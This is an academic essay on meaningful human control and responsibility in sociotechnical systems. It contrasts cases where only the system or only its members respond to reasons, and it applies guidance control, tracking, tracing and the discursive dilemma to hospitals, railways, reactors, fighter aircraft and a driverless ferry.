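# When a System and Its Members Respond to Reasons Differently: Control and Responsibility in Sociotechnical Systems

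## Control, reasons and responsibility, for persons and for systems

Hospitals, railways and armies act through sociotechnical systems, which consist of the people, machines, rules and procedures that together produce an outcome. A system's members are the people with a role in it, such as operators, engineers, managers and inspectors. Philosophers who write about responsibility usually start by asking whether one person could recognize the reasons for and against an act and behave accordingly. Some philosophers and engineers now ask the same question about whole systems. Either a system or its members can have this ability when the other lacks it, as two invented cases show.

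In a hospital, software ranks prescriptions for the pharmacy to fill. Its programmers trained it on old records to prioritize the kinds of orders that had gone smoothly. As a result, it delays orders for a certain painkiller whenever the patient's blood values show a particular pattern. A ward rule tells nurses to give a substitute if an order is more than an hour late. The pattern happens to mark a rare kidney condition in which the painkiller can kill, so patients with the condition get the substitute and everyone else gets the painkiller. The danger is a strong reason to withhold the drug from these patients, and the hospital reliably does so, although no doctor, nurse, pharmacist or programmer knows of the danger. This is system-only responsiveness, in which the system responds to a reason that none of its members responds to.

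At a level crossing, the barrier rises too soon after short trains. The signaller reports the fault, an engineer confirms it and asks for a new sensor, and the area manager backs the request. But the company's fault database closes any report that nobody repeats within a week, and short trains run only every second Sunday. Head office pays only to fix open faults, so it does not buy the sensor. All three members see the danger and do what their jobs allow, but the barrier still rises too soon. This is member-only responsiveness, in which members respond to a reason but the system's behaviour does not change.

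Suppose a train now hits a car at the crossing. "Who is responsible?" can be a question about causes, and then a badly placed sensor is as good an answer as any person. It can also be a question about accountability, that is, about who must answer for the collision by facing the inspectors, explaining and perhaps paying. The head of the railway may have to do all this without having heard of the crossing before. Fitness for blame takes more. A person is fit for blame only if she was in a position to see what was at stake and had enough control to act on what she saw. (One can think someone fit for blame and still decide not to blame her, as people do when they forgive.)

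Much confusion about machines comes from mixing up these senses. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, hold that someone who deploys an AI agent is answerable for what it does, regardless of fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. This is close to accountability, and one can accept it while doubting that she deserves blame. In the sense that matters for blame, a responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should answer but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes this problem from an epistemic one, in which someone is responsible but nobody can find out who, perhaps because so many people contributed to the work.

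### Guidance control

The most influential account of the control that blame requires comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their account is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible even if earlier causes fully determine what they do. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, introduces it with two cars. In an ordinary car, he steers right and could have steered left. In the second car, he also steers right, but a hidden defect in the steering would have made the car go right even if he had tried to go left. He never tries, so the defect plays no part in what happens. In the second car he lacks "regulative control", the power to make things go otherwise, but he still guides the car just as he guides the ordinary one. Fischer holds that this guidance control is all the control that responsibility requires.

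A person has guidance control of an action when it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way the action comes about. Ordinary practical reasoning is one mechanism, and a surgeon's electrode stimulating the brain is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanism as the narrower set of the agent's features that actually caused the action. To test for responsiveness, we hold the mechanism fixed and ask whether the person would have acted differently if the reasons had been different.

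The word "moderately" indicates that the test is stricter about recognizing reasons than about reacting to them. On Veluwenkamp's summary, the mechanism must lead the person to recognize the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in some. Someone who sees a good reason and ignores it out of laziness can therefore still be responsible, since the same mechanism would have moved her to act on another occasion. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes a contrasting example from this literature, in which an agoraphobic sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He recognizes the reason, since he agrees that he ought to help, but he can hardly react to it because his phobia keeps him indoors.

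Responsiveness to reasons is not enough for responsibility, because a manipulator could install it. Someone who secretly alters another person's brain, or brainwashes her, might leave her highly sensitive to reasons, but the reasoning would not be hers. The mechanism must therefore also be the agent's own, and for Fischer and Ravizza she makes it so by taking responsibility for it. This means she sees that her choices have effects in the world and that others may have moral reactions to her because of those effects, and she bases both beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She cannot blame the coin, because she knows it is random and chose to rely on it. The example is relevant here because part of the way she decides lies outside her head.

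Philosophers dispute the theory. Fischer concedes that many dislike making ownership depend on what the agent believes about herself, but thinks he could drop this requirement and keep his main claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others object that if a manipulated history destroys responsibility, a deterministic history might do so too. Those who applied guidance control to machines did not have to settle these disputes, because they wanted a good description of control and considered the theory a promising start, whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility.

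### From persons to systems

In the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, campaigners and many governments agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", so that humans remain responsible for the use of lethal force. But nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Having a person "in the loop" was plainly not enough, since that person might only press a button by reflex whenever a light goes on.

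Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of mechanisms inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point to theories on which the mind extends into tools and surroundings, and propose treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. The two conditions on a person's mechanism then become conditions on the system, with reasons-responsiveness becoming *tracking* and ownership becoming *tracing*. Both are necessary for meaningful human control.

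In Fischer and Ravizza's cases, a single agent recognizes a reason, reacts to it and owns the mechanism. In a sociotechnical system, one member may recognize the reason, a machine may react to it or fail to, and another person may understand the machine and expect to answer for it.

Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if she would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, use the example of a thermometer, which tracks temperature but not humidity because its mercury moves when the temperature changes and stays put when only the humidity does.

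A system can fail the part about facts even if it has made no errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the story of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error. It turned out to be detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow "wolf". The part about reasons concerns what the system does with the facts. If the people behind a weapon have reason to call off an attack because there are children at the target, the weapon must behave differently than it would if armed fighters were there. The two philosophers require only that the system meet a reasonable threshold of reliability, which depends on the purpose.

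Tracing requires at least one human being, somewhere in the design or use of the system, of whom two things are true:

- (a) She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- (b) She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward her because of those effects and her role.

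The same person must both know the machine's limits and expect to take the blame, so it is not enough for programmers to do the first and commanders the second. The idea of tracing responsibility comes from cases like that of the drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash goes back to when he chose to drink. In a system, responsibility can go back to another person. A pilot has a duty to check that the cockpit will let her do what she ought to do, but her checks rely on the work of engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed in their duty and she did not, that person may be responsible for the accident.

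Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also apply the contrast cases to systems. A system that fails tracking resembles a person acting from a phobia, and a system that fails tracing resembles a person under manipulation. The level crossing fits the comparison with the agoraphobic fairly well, since the people in it acknowledge the reason but the system as a whole does not respond to it. The hospital is more like the manipulated agent, because it responds to a reason that nobody in it has grasped. It is less certain that the hospital fails tracing, because clause (a) requires only that someone be in a position to understand, and a curious pharmacist might have looked into the late orders.

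Meeting the two conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have it under meaningful human control, and she is to blame because she has that control.

The framework has since spread well beyond weapons. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and drone swarms in crisis management, also moves from guidance control to tracking and tracing, and treats control as a property of the sociotechnical system. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) define a system very broadly, so that a driving system includes drivers and vehicles, the whole traffic environment, and the social, legal and political infrastructure around it. Human beings are therefore both parts of the system that has to respond to reasons and the people whose reasons it has to respond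 to.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio draw the consequence that ideally every element, the people included, should be as responsive to reasons as possible. This is sensible advice to a designer, but it does not guarantee a responsive whole. The signaller, the engineer and the manager all responded. (The theory of group agency has a relative of this problem in the discursive dilemma, where consistent voters produce inconsistent majorities.)

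### Whose reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but they do not specify whose. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even if it sometimes fails to track its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else involved, such as a designer, programmer or legislator.

There is a good case for this permission. A self-driving car ought to obey the public authority's traffic rules, not one driver's private reading of them. If control always meant control by the operator, making a car refuse a reckless command would count as a loss of human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio welcome the result that a car can need less human driving and yet be under more human control, through its designers and traffic policymakers.

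The permission also lets the two levels diverge. At the crossing, nothing the signaller, the engineer or the manager does affects the barrier. But the database closes old reports because its designers wanted a short list, and head office spends as the board wishes. Had the designers and the board wanted something else, the system would have behaved differently. Someone who takes them to be the relevant humans can conclude that the system tracks human reasons, while someone who starts from the signaller will conclude that it does not. Because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build relevance into the condition, they can reply that the danger to motorists is the *relevant* moral reason here, whatever the board wants. They also accept that, as a result, people who disagree about norms and values may disagree about whether a system is under control at all.

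Later writers have mostly chosen the relevant human case by case. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) uses the most permissive form of the account, counting a system as under control as long as the two conditions apply for some of the many people involved. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, considers only the driver. The 2018 definition allows both choices, and the same car could count as under control on one but not the other. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list the choice of the relevant human among the questions to be resolved in putting the theory into engineering practice, and Baum and colleagues still describe it as open in 2026.

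The hospital case also raises the question of what makes a reason somebody's. Veluwenkamp distinguishes a motivating reason, the consideration a person acts on, from a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of an act whether or not anyone has noticed it. Nobody at the hospital is motivated by the kidney danger. If tracking is about motivating reasons, the hospital at most tracks a very general one, the staff's wish not to harm patients. If it is about normative reasons, the hospital tracks the danger itself, and system-only responsiveness satisfies at least this part of the condition. Veluwenkamp argues for normative reasons because guidance control already depends on them. A drug addict, for example, acts on motivating reasons all the time but cannot respond to the good reasons she has for stopping.

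That reading makes it harder to get from tracking to a responsible person. On some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone, so a system's tracking of that reason doesn't identify anyone in particular. Veluwenkamp therefore prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible. Baum and colleagues try to keep using tracking to assign responsibility by tying reasons to roles. A supervisor's commitment to her students, for example, is a reason *for her* because she is their supervisor. They accept that this limits the framework to cases where the system tracks the reasons of some person in a role. Their example of a research-group lead whose AI agent handles her correspondence easily meets that condition. In the railway case, the signaller, engineer, area manager and board each have reasons that come with the job, but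 the barrier's behaviour varies only with the board's.

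## Two ways in which a system and its members come apart

People can do everything right without changing the outcome, so comparing a system with its members requires one test of responsiveness for people and another for systems.

A member responds to a reason if she recognizes it and, because of it, does something in her role that she would not otherwise have done. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls the ability to recognize reasons receptivity and the ability to act on them reactivity. Her response need not succeed. The signaller at the level crossing responded by reporting the fault, even though the barrier kept rising too soon. Requiring success would rule out member-only responsiveness by definition. Someone who fails to notice a danger does not respond to it, even if she should have noticed it, but whether she is to blame is a separate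 question.

The test for a system concerns only its behaviour. As in Baum and colleagues, the system must have been such that it would have acted differently if the reason had been different. The change in behaviour must also be appropriate to the reason, since a gas valve that opened wider during a leak would also be behaving differently. Finally, the system must respond this way across a reasonable range of circumstances, so one lucky shutdown is not enough.

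A gas leak in a school's boiler room can illustrate all four combinations.

| | At least one member responds | No member responds |
|---|---|---|
| The system responds | Both levels: the caretaker smells gas and shuts the valve. | System-only: nobody smells the gas, but a sensor shuts the valve. |
| The system does not respond | Member-only: the caretaker smells gas and turns the handle, but the handle no longer moves the valve. | Neither level: nobody smells the gas, and the valve stays open. |

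Which box a system belongs in can depend on the reason being considered. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an AI agent declines meetings on behalf of the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each refusal, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, however, it disproportionately turns down students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The agent responds well to reasons about the calendar, but not to the head's reason, as a supervisor, to see her students. The head does not respond to that reason either until she notices the pattern.

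### A danger that nobody can see

Three people run a chemical reactor from separate rooms. One reads the temperature, another the pressure and the third the coolant flow. High temperature, high pressure and weak coolant flow are harmless individually or in pairs, but all three together cause an explosion within a minute. An interlock, a device that automatically stops a machine under set conditions, receives signals from all three gauges and shuts the reactor down if the three conditions occur at once. One afternoon they do, and the interlock stops the reactor.

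Nobody in the three rooms recognized the danger. Each person knew one part of it, but the reason to stop the reactor was the combination of readings, and they had no time to phone each other and discover it. If any one of the readings had been normal, the reactor would have kept running, as it should have. This is a strict case of system-only responsiveness, at least during that minute.

It is also hard to call any of the three careless. Suppose each reading is abnormal on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, so that all three are abnormal on one day in a million. When the temperature is abnormal, the chance that the other two readings are also abnormal is one in ten thousand. If the staff stopped the reactor at every abnormal reading, they would stop it on about 29,700 days in a million to prevent one explosion.

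In the voting examples from the theory of group agency, a procedure combines the members' judgments. The reactor differs because its staff form no judgments about the danger that a procedure could combine. It also differs from the navigation of a ship, where several people supply bearings but one of them plots the position and sees the result.

### A danger that everybody can see

A driverless cable car is climbing towards a stretch of cable covered in ice. The attendants at both stations, the mechanic and the manager all see the ice and press their emergency stop buttons. But lightning has just burned out the wire between the buttons and the motor, so the car keeps going.

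Everyone with a role in the system recognizes the danger and responds correctly, yet the car moves exactly as it would if the cable were clear. In the level crossing case, the signaller's report reached a database before it disappeared, but here no input from any member reaches the machine.

Member-only responsiveness may not last. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* argues that operators can be responsible without overseeing everything, but only if they work in systems that sustain their capacity to respond. Feedback on their actions affects what they attend to later and how willing they are to intervene. If their reports get no response week after week, people may well stop sending them and eventually stop looking for problems. The system would then be in the box in which neither level responds, and an inspector who arrived after that would find only indifferent staff.

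A burned-out wire is an extreme case. In a large organization such as Boeing, a warning may have to pass through many people, any of whom can stop it.

### What the arrangement does to reliability

Suppose three detectors monitor a process. Each catches a danger with probability 0.6, and any one of them can stop the process. If they fail independently, all three miss the danger with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the process stops in 93.6% of dangerous cases.

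If a warning must pass through five people, each of whom independently passes it on with probability 0.9, it arrives with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Although each person is dependable, the group does much worse than the three mediocre detectors.

These figures depend on how the members are arranged. If the process stopped only when all three detectors caught the danger, the figure would fall from 0.936 to 0.216. If a warning from any one of the five people were enough, the figure for that group would rise from 0.59 to 0.99999.

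It also matters whether the members fail independently. If the same fog blinded all three detectors on the same occasions, together they would be no better than a single detector, at 0.6. But a shared cause of failure would make the chain of five people more reliable. If they all kept silent on the same occasions, perhaps because they feared the same manager, the warning would arrive with probability 0.9.

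Suppose the threshold of reliability that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require is 0.8. Each detector then falls below the threshold, although the three together meet it. In the chain, each person meets the threshold but the chain as a whole does not. A system can therefore differ from its members in general reliability just because of how the parts are connected.

This is weaker than what happened at the reactor and on the cable car, where the system and its members responded differently on a particular occasion. If the three detectors are people on watch, at least one of them has seen the danger whenever the process stops. Whenever the warning fails to arrive, at least one of the five has failed to pass it on. In about four out of five such failures, only one person is at fault, and the other four passed the warning on or would have done so.

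We cannot conclude anything about moral reasons from either figure. The 0.936 is the share of dangers that the detectors catch, and a permanently switched-off process would score 1 without responding to anything. We also need to know how often the process stops when there is no danger. If each detector independently raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of safe occasions, the three together stop the process on about 14 per cent of them.

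Even together, the two rates don't show why the process stops. A flour mill that shuts down when the air gets dusty may be protecting its workers or its machinery, and as long as the dust threatens both, the rates will be the same either way. To find out which, one would have to see whether the mill shuts down for dust that harms lungs but not machinery. The 0.59 figure also doesn't show that the five people's organization is indifferent to moral reasons. It is an average, and the chain might lose many small complaints but hardly any serious ones.

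### Did a designer respond first?

An engineer installed the reactor's interlock because she knew what the three conditions would cause together. One could object that she was the member who responded, years in advance, and that the shutdown was just her response taking effect.

A real case is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. Its software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a steep climb and then returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's own account, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014.

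Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes one of these rescues. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, saw the dive and repeatedly called to him to recover. The calls had no effect, but the F-16 rolled upright and climbed. Strictly, this case belongs in the box where both levels respond, since the instructor recognized the danger and did what he could, but the aircraft would have recovered without him.

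Two flights over Nevada in 2020 come closer to system-only responsiveness, because neither pilot was responding to the danger when the software took over. According to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, both pilots blacked out, and the software took over at about 2,600 feet on one flight and 4,000 feet on the other. The Air Force Safety Center said that both pilots regained consciousness during the climb and helped with it, but that their own actions would have come too late.

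The people behind Auto GCAS, however, had responded to it long before. Five computer scientists at the Air Force Research Laboratory devised the system in the 1980s. It was fully working by the early 1990s, when the programme stopped because of what the accident data seemed to show. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed those data and found that the study he had received did not account for flying hours. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. According to Airman Magazine, his research led the Air Force to approve the system.

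Many writers on meaningful human control would count such work as control. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes how designers, regulators and society can control an automated vehicle from a distance ("distal" control). Baum and colleagues likewise treat it as a form of oversight to set the terms on which a system will act.

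The best reply is to distinguish a kind of danger from an instance of it, and to specify the time at which no member responds. The designers knew that pilots sometimes black out and hit the ground, but they could not recognize that a particular F-16 over Nevada was about to crash one day in 2020, which was the reason to pull up at that moment.

A critic may object that a general policy covers its instances, so someone who sets an alarm clock for seven has, in a sense, got herself out of bed. That is fair, and so nobody should describe Auto GCAS as responding to a danger that no one had ever responded to. The same goes for the reactor. But it can still be true that, at a particular time, the system was responding to the danger and none of its members was. That time matters because it is when someone might still have stepped in.

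The designers of Auto GCAS wanted this division of labour. They ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Because not interfering ranks above preventing collisions, the software, which is meant for moments when the pilot does not respond, intervenes only when a crash is otherwise unavoidable.

Engineers plainly have a role in the systems they build. Declaring that designers are not members would also escape the objection, but it would ignore that role, and whether a system counted as a case of system-only responsiveness would then depend on where someone chose to draw its boundary.

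In the hospital case, nobody at any time recognized the danger to patients with the kidney condition. The hospital's programmers wanted orders to go smoothly, and whoever wrote the ward rule wanted patients to get pain relief without a long wait. Software that learns from records makes such cases possible, because its designers can choose the records without knowing every pattern in them.

### Is a thermostat responsive to reasons?

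A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold, and would not do so if the room were warm. The comfort of the people in a cold room is a reason to heat it, so on the behavioural test the thermostat responds to a reason. Many people will find this absurd. They will say that a thermostat reacts to a fact, but that nothing in it treats the cold as *counting in favour of* heating. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven invite this objection by comparing tracking to a thermometer.

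On Kozlovski's stricter account, a system satisfies tracking only if it identifies the relevant reasons, weighs them against each other and acts on the balance. A hiring system that looked only at candidates' experience would fail, even though experience is relevant.

The best reply is that a normative reason, as Veluwenkamp uses the term, is a fact. A system can therefore respond to one without having a mental state about it, provided its behaviour follows the fact *in so far as the fact is a reason*. We can test for this by keeping the fact the same and changing what it is a reason for. Baum and colleagues adopt the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that the same feature can favour an action in one case and count against it in another. Suppose a room is cold because someone has opened the windows to let out leaking gas, which the boiler's flame would ignite. The cold is no longer a good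 reason to turn on the heating, but the thermostat turns it on anyway.

The interlock does only a little better. It treats a high temperature differently depending on the other two readings, but it would still stop the reactor even if doing so also stopped the pumps that kept a second reactor from exploding.

Auto GCAS does better again. Flying close to the ground is not enough to set it off, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Its first requirement also rules out any manoeuvre beyond the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. The software therefore takes account of several considerations that can conflict. But people weighed these considerations when they ranked the requirements, and the software responds to only a narrow range of reasons. The system depends on the pilot to respond to any others, and the pilot can override it if conscious.

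The hospital is a good case of responsiveness to the danger only if the danger explains why the orders in the old records went badly. Patients with the telltale blood values may have fallen ill after taking the painkiller, and their illness may have disrupted the orders. In that case, the danger explains why the software delays such orders today. If a manufacturer made the drug safe, new records would look different, and software trained on them would stop delaying it. But those patients may instead have happened to be on a ward with a broken printer. The hospital would then be protecting its patients by luck, and it would go on delaying the drug after it had become safe.

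A system can do what a reason requires, reliably and not by accident, when none of its members recognizes that reason. The objection leaves this claim about behaviour intact but defeats the stronger claim that the system itself thereby recognizes the reason. Guidance control requires both recognition and reaction, and the interlock at most reacts, which makes it the reverse of the agoraphobic. System-only responsiveness is therefore not enough to make a system fit for blame. To blame the hospital itself, one would have to show that an organization can recognize reasons in a way that does not reduce to one of its members recognizing them.

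The cable car case raises neither difficulty, because its attendants recognize the danger in the ordinary sense of "recognize" and press their buttons while there is still time to stop the car.

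## The discursive dilemma and human-machine decisions

An influential argument that an organization can hold a view distinct from its members' views starts with a puzzle about courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. The first judge finds a valid contract but no breach. The second thinks the contract was invalid but that the defendant's behaviour would have breached it. The third finds both a valid contract and a breach. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If they vote separately on the contract and the breach and apply the law to the results, each point passes by two to one and he loses.

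The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases, which became known as the doctrinal paradox. In a conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on the final question. In a premise-based procedure, they vote on the considerations that bear on it, and those votes determine the answer. Both procedures seem sensible, but they can give opposite results when different people make up the majority on each premise, as in this case, where only the third judge belongs to both majorities.

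The paradox also arises when the law requires only one of two points. Pettit (2003) repeats an example in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* in which a court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge finds only the inadmissible evidence, another finds only the forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, even though the court rejects each ground for it by two to one.

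### Three workers and a pay rise

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the same thing can happen in any group that tries to decide on the basis of shared reasons. In his main example, employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Three workers judge as follows.

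| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker's judgments are consistent, but those in the bottom row are not. If the company uses the premise-based procedure, it adopts a pay sacrifice that every one of its members rejects, whereas in the court at least one judge agreed with the premise-based verdict. Pettit points out that a chairperson could then truthfully announce that the group intends to forgo the rise, even though no worker intends it. The conclusion-based procedure avoids this result, but it leaves the company unable to say which of the three premises it rejects.

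Pettit calls the problem the discursive dilemma. A group can let the majority decide every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

The dilemma can also arise gradually. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to spend more on other things too. One member wants to pay for defence by cutting other spending, another wants to cut defence and spend more elsewhere, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is coherent, but a majority opposes the tax rise and a majority supports each increase in spending. A party that adopted all three positions would be ridiculed. It could drop an earlier commitment instead, but if it always did so, nobody would take its commitments seriously. Pettit concludes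 that groups with a purpose are under great pressure to make their judgments consistent as a group, usually by letting past judgments settle new ones.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting rule of a certain broad kind can remove the problem. Their theorem is about a group of at least two people who judge several connected claims, including two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. List and Pettit assume that each person's judgments are complete (for every claim, she accepts either it or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from the claims she accepts).

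Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out four conditions that no rule for deriving the group's judgments can satisfy together:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of complete and consistent judgments that the members might hold.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are also complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity.** Everyone's judgments have equal weight, so it makes no difference who holds which.
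- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a claim depends only on what the members think of that claim, and it does so in the same way for every claim.

The three judges show why. Two accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both a contract and a breach. Under anonymity and systematicity, the court's judgment on a claim can depend only on how many judges accept it, so the rule must treat these three claims alike. If two supporters are enough, the court accepts all three claims and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the court rejects all three. Because its judgments must be complete, it must then hold that there was both a contract and a breach while denying that there was either.

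The argument also works for larger groups. We can add judges in pairs, one who finds both a contract and a breach and one who finds neither, and the three claims still have equal support. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept a claim and half its negation, so the rule has to accept both or neither.

The theorem therefore rules out simple majority voting and every other method that decides each claim separately by counting how many members accept it and applies the same threshold to every claim, including denials. A group can still be rational, but it has to give up one of the conditions.

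If the group gave up completeness, which is part of collective rationality, it could require larger majorities. According to Moen, if there are *k* claims, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes guarantees consistency. For the company's four questions, that is more than three quarters of the votes, so all three workers would have to agree. The company would then reject the pay sacrifice but have no view on the danger, the guard or the loss of pay.

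Another way out is to restrict the combinations of judgments that the rule must handle. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that the problem disappears if we can line the members up so that, on every claim, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three workers cannot be lined up this way, because each is alone in rejecting one of the premises and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

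A group could also give up anonymity and let one member's views count for more, but it would lose some of what the others know. List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity. The premise-based procedure does this by taking votes on some claims and deriving the rest. A distance-based procedure also gives up systematicity, by picking the consistent set of judgments that departs least from the members' votes in total. In the company's case, accepting all three premises and the sacrifice makes six departures, because it overrules one worker on each premise and all three on the sacrifice. Adopting any one worker's judgments makes only four. The distance-based procedure would therefore reject the sacrifice, though it would need a tie-break to choose among the three workers' judgments.

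List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgments depend on its members' judgments taken as a whole, but not claim by claim. Suppose a second company uses the same premise-based procedure, but its workers all think the danger trivial. They unanimously reject the pay sacrifice, as the first company's workers did, but their company rejects it too, whereas the first company adopts it. A company's decision depends only on its procedure and on what its workers think about the other questions. Pettit stresses that copying all the members' judgments, together with their dispositions to accept the procedure, would copy the group's judgments too.

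### Three inspectors and a ferry

A similar pattern can arise when a machine applies the procedure. Suppose three inspectors check a driverless ferry before it crosses a bay. Each examines the hull, the engine and the sea, and enters a finding for each on a tablet. The software adopts the majority finding on each point, and the ferry leaves if all three are in order. The last column shows whether each inspector would approve the crossing, which the tablet gives them no way to record.

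| | Hull sound? | Engine sound? | Sea calm enough? | Sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inspector B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspector C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ferry leaves, although every inspector thinks it should stay in port. If the programmers had written a conclusion-based rule, it would have stayed there given the same findings.

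One important difference is that the company's workers can talk it over and vote again if they see that they are about to adopt something they all reject. Moen notes that Pettit favours this kind of deliberation as a way of resolving inconsistencies. The inspectors have no chance to deliberate, because the ferry leaves as soon as the last of them sends in her findings.

Three people see a reason to stop and the ferry sails anyway, but this is member-only responsiveness only if there is such a reason. If inspector B has found a real crack that her colleagues missed, she has responded to the danger by reporting it, and the ferry's behaviour has not changed. If the majority is right on every point, each inspector has made one mistake and the ferry is fit to sail. The good condition of the hull, engine and sea together is then a reason for sailing that no inspector recognizes. If the software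 reliably gets such cases right, this is system-only responsiveness. The table fits both cases because it records the inspectors' judgments but not whether they are correct.

### Where the resemblance ends

The discursive dilemma concerns whether judgments are consistent with each other, either at one time or, as with the political party, over months. Responsiveness to reasons is a disposition to behave differently in different situations, so we cannot infer it from a single table of judgments.

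To assess the ferry's software, we need to know how it would perform over many mornings. Suppose that each inspector gets each point right nine times in ten, independently of the others and of her other findings. When everything is in order, the software lets the ferry sail about 92 per cent of the time. A direct vote on whether to sail would let it go about 82 per cent of the time, because an inspector who is mistaken about even one point would vote against sailing. But when the hull is cracked and everything else is in order, the software lets the ferry sail about 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.9 per cent for a direct vote. A rule that kept the ferry in port whenever any inspector reported a fault would let it sail with a cracked hull only about once in 1,900 times, but would also cancel 61 per cent of safe crossings. Which rule responds best to the reasons depends on how much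 worse a sinking is than a delay. We cannot choose between the three rules on grounds of consistency, because they all give consistent results.

A system can be consistent but quite unresponsive to reasons. If the workers' company had decided years ago that electricity was harmless and derived all its later decisions from that, its judgments might be perfectly consistent while people kept getting shocks. Conversely, a clinic whose two databases conflict about a patient's allergy can still reliably protect the patient if its software withholds the drug whenever either database lists the allergy.

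List and Pettit use "individual responsiveness" to mean that a group's view on each question follows its members' votes. A group that closely follows those votes when the voters are all wrong is responsive to its members but not to the facts. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) requires more than consistency, since a group agent must also act flexibly as its goals require, across varied scenarios. This is closer to reasons-responsiveness, but the requirement comes from an account of what agents are, and a voting table cannot establish that a group meets it.

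Machines also need not resemble voters. The reactor's temperature gauge makes no judgment about the pressure, so it lacks the complete set of judgments that the theorem assumes. The person reading the gauge lacked one too, so the theorem doesn't apply to the reactor. The theorem also doesn't cover software that gives only a probability that a hull is cracked, because List and Pettit consider only yes-or-no judgments. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, dispute the fit even for groups of people, denying that the conditions behind List and Pettit's argument for group agents are naturally read as a description of groups.

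Member-only responsiveness can arise without voting or disagreement. Everyone at the cable car agreed that it should stop, so any sensible way of combining their judgments would have given the right answer, but a wire had burned out. At the level crossing, the signaller, the engineer and the area manager also agreed about the barrier. The discursive dilemma requires people who disagree about the premises, so it could not have arisen among them, and a better voting rule would not have helped in either case.

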